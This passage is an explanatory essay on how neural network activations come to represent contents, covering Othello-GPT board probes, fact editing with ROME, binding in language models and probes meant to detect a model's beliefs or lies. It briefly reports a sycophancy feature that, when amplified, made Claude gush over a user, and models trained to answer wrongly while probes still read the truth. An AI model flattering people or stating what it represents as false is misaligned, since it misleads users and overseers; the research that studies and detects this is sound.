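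- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

Harding imagines BERT, a 2018 language model, judging whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejecting "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if something in BERT represents parts of speech and misrepresented "waltzes".

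To test for information, we train a probe. Let Z be the property (here, noun or verb) and h the activations. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z before we look at the activations and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees that the information is there. If nouns and verbs are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.1 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.9 bits.

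To test for use, we change the activations from h to a(h) in a way that makes the probe less certain. If g(h) stands for the probabilities that the probe assigns, the change must satisfy

H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

It must also leave everything else alone, so a probe for any other property Y should give nearly the same probabilities as before:

D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the output gets worse after such a change, the system was using the information.

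The second condition matters because the same activations can carry several contents. In "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", perhaps because it represents "man" as singular. If removing the information about grammatical number eliminates this difference, the reason may be that BERT was using that information, or that the removal also damaged its representation of the sentence's structure. Williams and colleagues report Harding's argument that iterative null space projection, a popular way of erasing information, can't rule out the second possibility.

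To test for misrepresentation, we change the activations until probes correctly classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then accepts the sentence, it had misrepresented the word.

Harding treats the criteria as building blocks for a theory and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient. The tests are also idealised. Nobody can check every other property, and the probes stand in for how later layers read the activations, which is usually unknown. Harding therefore requires an intervention to work for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in, but leaves open exactly which probes those are.

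*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts almost the same information condition and a similar condition about use, but argues that a general account shouldn't make representation relative to a task. It also drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes standards specifically for beliefs, also considers this criterion redundant.

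The cat unit is a reason to keep the requirement that a representation can be mistaken. Without it, "cat-shaped thing" will always fit at least as well as "cat". But the unit's responses to toy cats count as mistakes only if the task is to find cats, and Harding stipulates what the task is. Someone who stipulates that the task is to find cat-shaped things will get a different content from the same unit and the same interventions.

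### The Othello board

Othello-GPT, a network that learned Othello from lists of moves, is the best-known case in which researchers tested both information and use. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Knowing which moves are legal requires knowing the colours of the discs, which can change many times during a game.

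Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares, such as E3, in the order they were played. It was given no description of the board, the colours of the discs or which squares were adjacent. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

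*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents the result through a story. You are playing Othello, and something outside keeps calling out moves that are nearly always legal. You then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. You would naturally conclude that whatever is calling out the moves uses the seeds to keep track of the game. You could check by replacing one seed with the other kind and listening for a change in the calls.

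Li and colleagues used probes to look for a representation of the board in the model's activations. A non-linear probe (a small neural network) predicted from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7%. The error rate was about 26% on a copy of the model with random weights, so the probe wasn't simply computing the board state itself from a record of the moves.

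The researchers then adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite colour. They did this at several consecutive layers, because later layers could otherwise recover the original board from earlier activity. They counted the illegal moves the model predicted and the legal moves it left out, based on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. For boards that no legal game could produce, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Those boards could not have appeared in training, so the model wasn't recalling what usually comes next.

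Othello-GPT does well on Harding's first two criteria, information and use. The probe shows that the model's activations carry information about the board, and the edits are good evidence that the model uses it, although they replace information about a square instead of removing it. There is also indirect evidence that the edits did not affect the other squares, because the legal moves on the altered board depend on those squares too.

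The evidence for misrepresentation is less direct, because it comes from mistakes that the researchers caused. After an edit, the activations no longer match the real game, and the model recommends moves that are illegal in it. Harding's test would instead start with a mistake the model made without an edit, correct the square it had wrong, and check whether its moves became legal. The model's error rate is 0.01%, so there are few such mistakes to test.

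### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues also tried linear probes, which can only compute a fixed weighted sum of activations. These misclassified at least 20% of squares, and the researchers concluded that the model's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. This seemed to be evidence against the idea that networks store features as directions.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the problem to the labels. The model plays both sides in turn, so they trained a linear probe to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

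| Probe | What it reads | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | Black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

Algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Suppose the activations contain m and t along separate directions. A disc is black when m = t and white otherwise. A linear probe for colour computes w₁m + w₂t + b, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones.

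- The black cases are m = t = 1 and m = t = −1. Their outputs add up to 2b, so b must be positive.
- The white cases are m = 1, t = −1 and m = −1, t = 1. Their outputs also add up to 2b, so b must be negative.

No weights can satisfy both requirements, but a non-linear probe can in effect multiply m by t. The linear probe's poor score also fits this account. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time.

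With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a single vector at each layer. Adding the "mine" direction for a square turned the opponent's disc there into the player's own and left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit. Adding the "empty" direction removed a disc and left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found the linear code, even in a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

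The earlier probe decoded the board correctly. Once we know whose turn it is, we can infer whether E6 is black from whether it is "mine", and vice versa. Changing one therefore changes the other, which is why Li and colleagues' edits worked. But activity along a given direction means "mine" throughout a game, while the colour it stands for is black when Black is about to move and white when White is. "Mine" is therefore the better choice if we want each vehicle to keep the same content.

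People see black and white discs, so those were the natural contents to look for. Nanda and colleagues describe this as a danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They also warn that we can't always say which description is the natural one. In a model of physics, for example, a neuron's activation might be the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a non-linear representation of distance. But the force of gravity depends on the square of the distance, so we could equally call it a linear representation of the quantity the model needs. A bottom-up investigator, like Lewis's interpreter, has to decide which properties are natural enough to be contents.

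We can narrow the choice by asking what later layers can easily extract. Their neurons first compute weighted sums, so a property that lies along a direction is immediately available to them. This favours "mine" over "black", regardless of how the board looks to us. It also led Nanda and colleagues to find a direction for discs that the last move had flipped, a property an observer might not have thought of. Subtracting this direction for such a disc reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

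The board only partly explains how Othello-GPT chooses moves. From about the middle of the game, the model often gets the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the first one where the probes read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may use shortcuts late in the game, when most of the empty squares are legal moves anyway. Yet editing the model's representation of the board still works late in the game, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99. The model apparently uses the board alongside other methods, so a network can rely only partly on a piece of information.

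### A unit for flattery

A unit can carry information about something and help to cause it without representing it. Templeton and colleagues found a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on gushing compliments. When they increased its activation, Claude praised the brilliance of a user who claimed to have invented the saying "stop and smell the roses". The latent, which researchers call a sycophancy feature, may only mark a trait of the model without representing it.

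Harding's criteria are a partial safeguard, because they concern properties of the input. A unit that merely makes the model flatter people does not meet them. However, this latent also responds to compliments in text the model is only reading, so it might represent something about that text.

One test would be to ask the model which of several letters are sycophantic, with and without the latent. If removing it made these judgements worse but did not affect judgements about politeness and enthusiasm, that would be evidence that the latent helps to represent flattery. If removing it changed only the model's own tone, the latent would look more like a trait. The two cases also differ in whether the latent can be mistaken. A representation of flattery is wrong if it is active when nobody is flattering anyone, but a tendency to flatter isn't wrong when it has no effect.

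### What training selected

If use depends on the task, we need a way to decide what the task is. Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan and Dretske developed in the 1980s, base the answer on the system's history. In these theories, evolution or learning gives a state the function of indicating something or of helping the system respond to it, and the state represents that thing.

Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, illustrates the idea with a frog that snaps at small black flying things. Frogs kept this habit because many of those things were nutritious flies. Their size and colour didn't themselves benefit the frogs. So when a frog catches a small black thing that isn't food, its behaviour has failed, even if the frog can't tell the difference.

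This is harder to apply to the cat unit. The frog's ancestors ate the flies, but the classifier's training process had no contact with cats. It compared the network's outputs with labels that people had chosen by looking at the same pictures. If the labellers wrote "cat" because they saw cats, we could say that the unit has the function of detecting cats. But training would have gone the same way if some of the cats had been replicas that fooled the labellers, so the training history also fits "cat-shaped thing" and even "picture that people label 'cat'".

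Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and that hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails at stating facts but succeeds at predicting what people write. In Williams's view, which of these is its task depends on how it was trained. Pretraining adjusts the weights according to the actual next word, whether or not that word makes the sentence true. Later training often rewards answers that human raters judge to be honest and helpful, so the truth of an answer can help explain why the model gives it.

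This distinction is useful, but rewarding answers that raters think are true differs from rewarding true answers. A rater who hasn't heard about Kraków will reward "Warsaw". We can reply that raters are usually right, and that this is why their approval tends to produce accurate answers. But then we are treating some causes of a reward as its real target and others as interference, much as we did with the cats and the labels.

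Theories on which history fixes content also have the strange consequence that two physically identical systems can differ in content. Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a perfect physical duplicate of a person. This Swampman behaves just like the original, but he has no evolutionary or personal history, so on a classic teleosemantic theory his states would have no content. The equivalent for networks is a random number generator that happens to produce the exact weights of a trained model. Landau and Keren explain Nicholas Shea's less extreme version of the theory, on which Swampman starts without settled content but can acquire it as he interacts with the world and learns from the results. A network with frozen weights may never acquire content this way.

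### Lucie's credit score

Teleosemantics is one form of externalism, the view that content depends partly on a system's history and surroundings. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend externalism about AI systems with the story of Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage application after a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550. She wants to know what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness.

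The bank shows her the network's ten layers and its calculations, which don't help. It then explains that SmartCredit started as a general-purpose network. Programmers trained it on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its scores were close to those human credit assessors had given. With other training data, the same program might have learned to predict people's political affiliation or favourite films.

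For an externalist, this history is part of what makes 550 a credit score. Saul Kripke argued that a name can refer to someone through a chain of uses that leads back to the person's naming, even if most of what the speaker believes about that person is false. Cappelen and Dever adapt this idea to SmartCredit. Human assessors had already judged people's creditworthiness, and training connected the network's outputs to those judgements. They argue that existing externalist theories are too closely tied to human beings, so we need more abstract versions that don't depend on things like a speaker's intentions.

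Suppose another company trained a network to predict something else from the same kind of data and happened to end up with SmartCredit's exact weights. No probe or intervention could distinguish the two networks, but an externalist could say that their outputs mean different things. If the externalist is right, bottom-up assignment has to consider a network's training history as well as its activations and weights. This isn't a major practical obstacle, because developers can keep much better records of a network's training than anyone has of a person's childhood.

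Externalism also allows SmartCredit to be wrong about Lucie. If its scores are about creditworthiness, a biased score is false. But the programmers trained it to match the assessors, who may have had the same bias, and in that case the score accurately predicts what an assessor would have said. The causal history includes both the assessors' judgements and the facts they were trying to judge, so externalism needs a further principle to choose between them. Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing between theories of content by how much knowledge they would give the interpreter. The content of the score then depends partly on the people who interpret it, which brings this causal theory closer to the top-down approach than one might expect.

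Lucie then points to a single neuron whose output begins with the number 13,483 and asks what that means about her. The bank replies that individual neurons don't mean anything, and that only the network as a whole assesses her. An externalist can disagree, because a neuron also has a causal history. But nobody labelled the neuron's outputs during training, so its history is much harder to connect with any particular content.

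### Position among other positions

Paul Churchland offered a different account, called state-space semantics, in which the content of a state depends on its position in the space of activations relative to all the other states. For example, the point for orange lies between the points for red and yellow, and far from the point for blue. A network can represent orange this way without any single neuron standing for it.

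Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this presupposes what it should explain. My state for orange can have the same position as yours only if our spaces have the same dimensions. If two dimensions are the same when they represent the same thing, such as brightness, we still need an account of what dimensions represent. Besides, no two people have the same neurons or exactly the same range of concepts. If a state's content depends on its position among all the others, no two people would ever share a thought.

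Churchland replied that relative distances can match even if the dimensions don't, and he drew on a measure that Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell had developed. They gave two networks the same inputs, listed the distances between every pair of activation points in each network, and calculated the correlation between the two lists. A small example shows how this works:

| | Network A (two neurons) | Network B (three neurons) |
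|---|---|---|
| Red | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Orange | (3, 0) | (1, 1, 7) |
| Yellow | (3, 4) | (9, 1, 7) |
| Distance from red to orange | 3 | 6 |
| Distance from orange to yellow | 4 | 8 |
| Distance from red to yellow | 5 | 10 |

The networks have different numbers of neurons and no activation vectors in common, but the correlation is 1 because every distance in B is twice the distance in A. Laakso and Cottrell trained real networks to classify colours and found that they arrived at similar arrangements, even with different numbers of neurons and different input encodings. This is a good answer to the complaint that we can't compare different networks. It also lets us say that two people's contents are similar without being identical.

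Position is a weaker answer to what fixes content. Three towns that are 30, 40 and 50 kilometres apart have the same pattern of distances as the three colours. The points stand for colours because they occur when the network receives colours, and the measure already uses this fact to decide which point in A to compare with which point in B. We can use position to work out how a network's contents relate to one another, but we need something else to connect them to the world.

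Landau and Keren make a similar point about the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Its supporters found that as AI models get larger and better, they become more alike in the distances they place between inputs. The supporters took this as evidence that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that even if two models organise their inputs in the same way, this doesn't determine what either one represents. They also cite later work by Gröger and colleagues, who found that much of the similarity disappeared after they corrected for the chance matches that larger models produce.

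In a 2007 paper on connectionist networks, Shea kept Churchland's state space but proposed that the vehicles are clusters of points, because clusters explain how a network can classify samples it wasn't trained on. After training, the points for samples of the same kind often gather in a cluster, and the network treats a new sample that lands there like the samples already in it. This proposal avoids some of Fodor and Lepore's objection, because a cluster can move a little, or a new one can appear elsewhere, without changing the contents of all the others. The seven separate days of the week that Gupta and colleagues found in Llama would fit the proposal well. But if toy cats land in the same cluster as cats, we still have to decide what the cluster represents.

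### When a matching structure counts

State-space semantics is related to a family of theories on which a representation works like a map. On these theories, a set of internal states has the same pattern of relations as a set of things in the world, and this helps determine what the states represent. The classic example is the rat's place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, and a rat may use this pattern to plan a route.

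Matches of this kind are easy to find. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but as Williams notes, that has nothing to do with the frog. He therefore adds two requirements, taken largely from Shea. Later processing must respond to the relations among the internal states, and the match must help explain why the system succeeds at its task.

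Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first requirement. Williams describes a study in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick asked models for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the models added a vector that changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector while a model was processing China, the answer tended to change to "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, but the results suggest that the models use a roughly constant relation between countries and capitals.

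The second requirement is harder to test, because the structure of language also resembles that of the world. Words for similar colours occur in similar sentences, so a model whose states match the arrangement of colours may only be matching how people use colour words. This explanation is especially hard to rule out for a model trained only on text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compare such a model to an octopus that taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages without ever seeing the things they describe, such as coconuts.

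Williams suggests an experiment to separate the two explanations. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so researchers could push a model's states closer either to the real pattern of countries and capitals or to the pattern of which words occur together, and see which helps more. Chen and colleagues did something like the first half of this. They found directions for latitude and longitude in two language models and moved the models' states for cities along them. Moving a city's state away from its true location made the models much worse at naming its country, while moving it closer helped only a little.

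Williams's two reservations are that Chen and colleagues didn't compare the map with the pattern of words, and that they counted true answers as successes although both models were trained only to predict text. He thinks they should have checked whether the edits made the models better or worse at predicting what people write. The same edit could be an improvement by one standard and damage by the other. So even an experiment on a single direction depends on a view of what the whole model is doing.

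## Building beliefs and goals out of represented concepts

A bottom-up investigator who has found directions that represent Greg and Italy hasn't yet shown that the network believes Greg lives in Italy. The investigator still has to work out how the network combines the two concepts into a proposition, where it stores the proposition when nobody is asking about Greg, and what makes the proposition a belief rather than a goal, a supposition or a record of what somebody else thinks. Strawman, Lewis's invented opponent, held that believing something is having a sentence stored in the right way, but this account is incomplete until someone specifies the right way.

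### Matching names with countries

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an activation vector for each token at every layer. After it reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", directions for two people and two jobs might be active. The same directions would be active if Greg were the physicist and Laura the nurse. The binding problem is the task of keeping track of which concepts go together.

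Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve it by adding tags. Suppose a text tells the model that Alice lives in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one. On their hypothesis, the activation vector for each name or country is a sum:

z = f + b

Here f depends on the word, and the binding vector b depends only on whether the word belongs to the first pair or the second. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose binding vector goes with Bob's.

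They tested this on LLaMA 30B by exchanging the tags. Nobody can observe a tag on its own, but the difference between two tags is easy to estimate. They subtracted the activations for the first name from those for the second and averaged over many texts with different names, so that the names cancelled out. They then added this difference to the first name's activations and subtracted it from the second's, and did the same for the countries. If the hypothesis is right, exchanging the tags on only the names or only the countries should make the model place Alice in Bangkok, and exchanging both should change nothing.

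| Change to the activations | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size for both | 97% | 100% |

Moving the activations of the two names past each other hardly affected the answers, so the tags are not simply positions in the text. Some tags also work in unrelated tasks. On the question about capitals with three people, where guessing would give 33% accuracy, tags from the capitals task itself gave 88%, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from short biographies gave only 47%.

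Feng and Steinhardt say that a model "believes" a text if its answers fit that text, and is confused if its answers fit no text. They say this is only shorthand, but it means they used the model's answers as a whole to decide which propositions its activations encoded. This is a small piece of top-down interpretation.

### Reading out whole propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built on this to read propositions from a 13-billion-parameter model. Chalmers gives LivesIn(Greg, Italy) as an example of what the method produces. It has three steps:

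1. Train a probe for each of four categories: names, countries, jobs and foods. A probe has one direction for every item in its category. It reports the item whose direction is most active at a token, or nothing if no direction passes a threshold.
2. Find the part of activation space that carries the tags. The researchers removed the difference between the tags of two pairs, which left the model guessing. They then pushed a name's activations in a direction x and a country's in a direction y, and measured the probability F(x, y) of the right answer. The second derivative of F shows which directions restore the pairing when combined. They kept the 50 most important dimensions out of 5,120.
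3. For each country, job or food that a probe reports, choose the name whose activity in those 50 dimensions matches best.

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple template sentences about two people, then tested them on short stories containing the same facts and on Spanish translations of the stories. They scored each result by dividing the number of correct propositions in it by the number of distinct propositions in the result and the right answer combined. With six facts per text, a result with five correct propositions and one wrong one would score 5/7, or 0.71.

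| Text | Score from asking the model | Score from the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short stories after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after training the model to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

The probes did worse on a stricter measure, getting all six facts right for 55% of the short stories, compared with 93% for asking the model. But the last two rows are impressive, because the activations still matched the text when the model's answers didn't.

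The people in these texts were invented, so the probes could only recover what the text said about them. A model has to keep track of who lives where even if it takes the story to be fiction. The method can therefore identify propositions the model represents, but not which of them it accepts as true. This means the results don't establish that the model knew where Greg lived and said something else.

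The propositions are also simpler than they look, because no probe detects the relation between Greg and Italy. The method assigns each category a single relation, so it outputs "LivesIn" whenever it pairs a name with a country. It can't express that Greg has left Italy or has never been there. When the text mentioned three people, the method's similarity measure also didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

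### Longer lists and moving objects

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found in *Mixing Mechanisms* that models use several methods of binding at once. Suppose a text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, then asks what Tim loves. The model could look up the fourth pair, look for whatever goes with Tim, or follow a pointer directly to "tea".

To separate these methods, the researchers copied the activations at the last token of a different text into this one. In the other text, Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about her. A model relying on position should answer "jam", which is second in the original list. One that looks up the name should answer "ale", and one that follows the pointer should answer "pie". With 20 pairs, position determined the answers near the beginning and end of the list but only about 20% of those in the middle, where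 the other two methods mattered more. So how the model joins two concepts depends on where the sentence comes in the list, even when the sentences have the same form.

Facts that change are harder still. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2", then asked what was in one of the boxes. At the last token of the question, probes for whether an object was in that box were nearly 90% accurate. But probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30% accuracy for objects the text had mentioned, where chance was about 12%.

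Tang and colleagues conclude that the models collect the relevant information only when the question makes clear which box matters, rather than updating a record of all the boxes as they read. To represent taking an object out of a box, a model attaches a tag that makes the model less likely to name that object at all. The researchers used this crude representation of removal to predict new kinds of mistakes, which they then found.

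Othello-GPT, by contrast, seems to keep track of the whole board. This difference matters for whether the language model believes that the watch is in Box 1 before anyone asks. A top-down theorist can say that it does, because the model is already disposed to answer correctly. A bottom-up theorist who requires a stored proposition has to say that the belief forms only when the question is asked, or else look for it in a more scattered form than these probes could detect.

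### Tracing a stored fact

The facts about Greg and the boxes came from the text in front of the model. A model also answers questions about the world without any such text, so it must store something in its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues looked for where it does this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

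- In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model usually gets the answer wrong.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one activation vector from the clean run.

The effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer in GPT-2 XL by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points.

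Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward parts accounted for most of the effect at the subject's name. Meng and colleagues therefore proposed that feed-forward parts in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's name, and that attention later carries these facts to the end of the prompt.

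They tested the proposal by changing facts. Their editing method, ROME, treats a table of weights W in one feed-forward part as a memory that turns a key vector k, which identifies the subject, into a value vector v, which carries what the model recalls about it:

Wk = v

The editor obtains the key k\* by averaging the activations for the subject's name after various random openings. The new value v\* is a vector that makes the model give the desired answer while changing as little as possible how it completes "The Space Needle is a". The new table is

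W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces. Multiplying W′ by k\* cancels the denominator and leaves v\*, as intended. Other subjects use the same table, so the edit can affect them too. If C is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, a subject whose key has a similarity of 0.6 to k\* has its value shifted by 60% of the change. The actual C makes the disturbance to typical keys as small as possible.

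In a test on 7,500 false facts, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one every time, and for 96% of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more likely than the false one 75% of the time, compared with 78% before any edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also changed every targeted fact, but afterward the true answer was more likely for only 40% of the similar subjects.

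### Moving the Eiffel Tower

The best-known edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. According to Chalmers, the edited model also gives related answers, such as advising people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) compared the learned features active inside the network before and after this edit, and found that features for Roman history, mythology and the Church had appeared while features for French history had disappeared.

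This edit resembles a change of belief but doesn't generalize as a change of belief should. Chalmers notes that the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. Meng and colleagues had already reported that their edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Chalmers adds that the edits seem to depend on words more than concepts, since a model can treat "cheese" and "fromage" quite differently. The blog post *But is it really in Rome* reports that ROME can make about ten edits before the model's performance deteriorates, although MEMIT, a later method that spreads edits over several layers, can make thousands.

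Researchers have also tested how far edits spread to other facts. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates these tests with the singer Prince. If an edit gives Prince a new sibling, the model should also change its answers about the sibling's profession and about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince. It should not change its answer about Prince's mother. *SUIT* (2025) introduced a new editing method and compared it with two others on 100 edits of this kind:

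| What the test requires | AlphaEdit | SUIT | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the new fact under another name for the subject | 100% | 100% | 13% |
| Combining it with a fact about the new sibling | 48% | 50% | 26% |
| Recognising the subject from a description | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drawing logical consequences | 21% | 26% | 19% |
| Leaving unrelated facts about the subject alone | 60% | 50% | 22% |

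The identical scores of zero may be partly due to the test, but the other results are not much better. Some of the successes may also come from copying the edit. *PropMEND* (2025) found that 32% of the questions about consequences in its test set had answers that appeared word for word in the edit.

People also miss some consequences of what they learn, so these failures alone don't prove that the edited model lacks the new belief. But someone who thought the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would name it when asked about towers in Rome. In the top-down view, a belief has to help make sense of a wide range of behaviour, and the edit changes only part of that range. Anyone who instead identifies the belief with the edited weights has to explain why those weights have so few of a belief's usual effects.

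### Where a fact is and where to change it

Meng and colleagues took their successful edits in the middle layers as confirmation that the facts were stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time. They traced 652 facts that the model GPT-J stated correctly, and found that many had their strongest effects outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. They then edited each fact at nine layers and compared the results with the traces.

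The traces were almost no help in predicting where an edit would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, edits did slightly worse when the trace there was stronger (a correlation of −0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the strength of the trace raised this only to 94.8%.

The first of these figures is less informative than it seems. ROME's average success rate was above 96% at every layer except the last, so much of the variation was probably the difference between the last layer and the others. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and tasks, including erasing and strengthening a fact, and the traces never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation. The connection was strongest in a task that closely copied causal tracing, in which they trained the model to give the true answer despite noise in the subject's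 name.

Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override information from others. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so if several layers each push the total a little towards "Paris", one edited layer can push it further towards "Rome". It doesn't matter much whether that layer originally had anything to do with the tower.

This weakens a common way of identifying vehicles, in which researchers change a component and treat the expected change in output as confirmation that the component represents something. Hase and colleagues' results show that such a change can succeed in a component that did not carry the original information. Causal tracing locates the information about the tower during a particular run, and that location can differ from the places where an edit would change the answer.

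### The same proposition, held differently

Even if we solved both problems and could find the proposition that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome wherever a network represented it, we still wouldn't know whether the network believed the proposition, was only supposing it, was keeping track of someone else's belief, or had the goal of making it true. Chalmers points out that causal tracing concerns only belief or knowledge, and that it isn't obvious how to extend probes to goals. Tracing could use sentences such as "My goal is that…", but that would show how a model produces statements about its goals, which may not match its actual goals.

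Most research on this problem has looked for a mark of belief, meaning a difference in a model's activations between statements it takes to be true and statements it takes to be false, whatever they are about. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe on the activations for true and false sentences.

A probe trained on labels can only learn what the labellers believe. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using a fact about logic, namely that a statement and its negation can't both be true. They turned each yes-no question into two texts, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". They then adjusted the activations so that the average was the same for both groups, to stop a probe from simply detecting which word the text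 contained. The probe gives each text a probability of being true, p₊ for "yes" and p₋ for "no", and training minimises the average over all questions of

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term penalises a probe that achieves consistency by outputting 0.5 for every input.

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
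|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The resulting probes, trained without labels, were about 71% accurate across six models and ten datasets, four percentage points better than asking the models directly. However, a perfect probe would still have a loss of zero if all its answers were reversed, so the loss can't determine which end of the direction means "true".

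### Alice's opinion

The reversed probe is one case of a more general problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that the loss can't distinguish truth from any other property that gives each question a yes or a no. If h is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, on any basis, then a probe with p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has zero loss. The first term, [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², is zero, and so is the second, because one of the two probabilities is always zero.

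The proof shows only that such probes are possible, but the researchers found that training often produces them when another property stands out more than truth. When they added one of two irrelevant words to each question at random, many of the probes learned to detect which word it was. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice about whether a film review was positive, probes tended to learn her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

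A method for finding a model's beliefs must exclude Alice's opinion, which behaves like a belief under negation because it is a belief, though not the model's. Goals also satisfy the loss. If h is 1 whenever the network aims to make the answer "yes", the loss is again zero, so long as the network never aims at both an outcome and its opposite. The model's beliefs, other people's beliefs and sensible goals are all consistent, so consistency can't distinguish them.

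### Failures with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both kinds of probe in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) and found basic failures in both. Azaria and Mitchell's probes did well on new statements similar to those they had learned from, but their accuracy often fell to chance or below on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Burns and colleagues' method could find probes that had a low loss but were poor at telling true statements from false ones.

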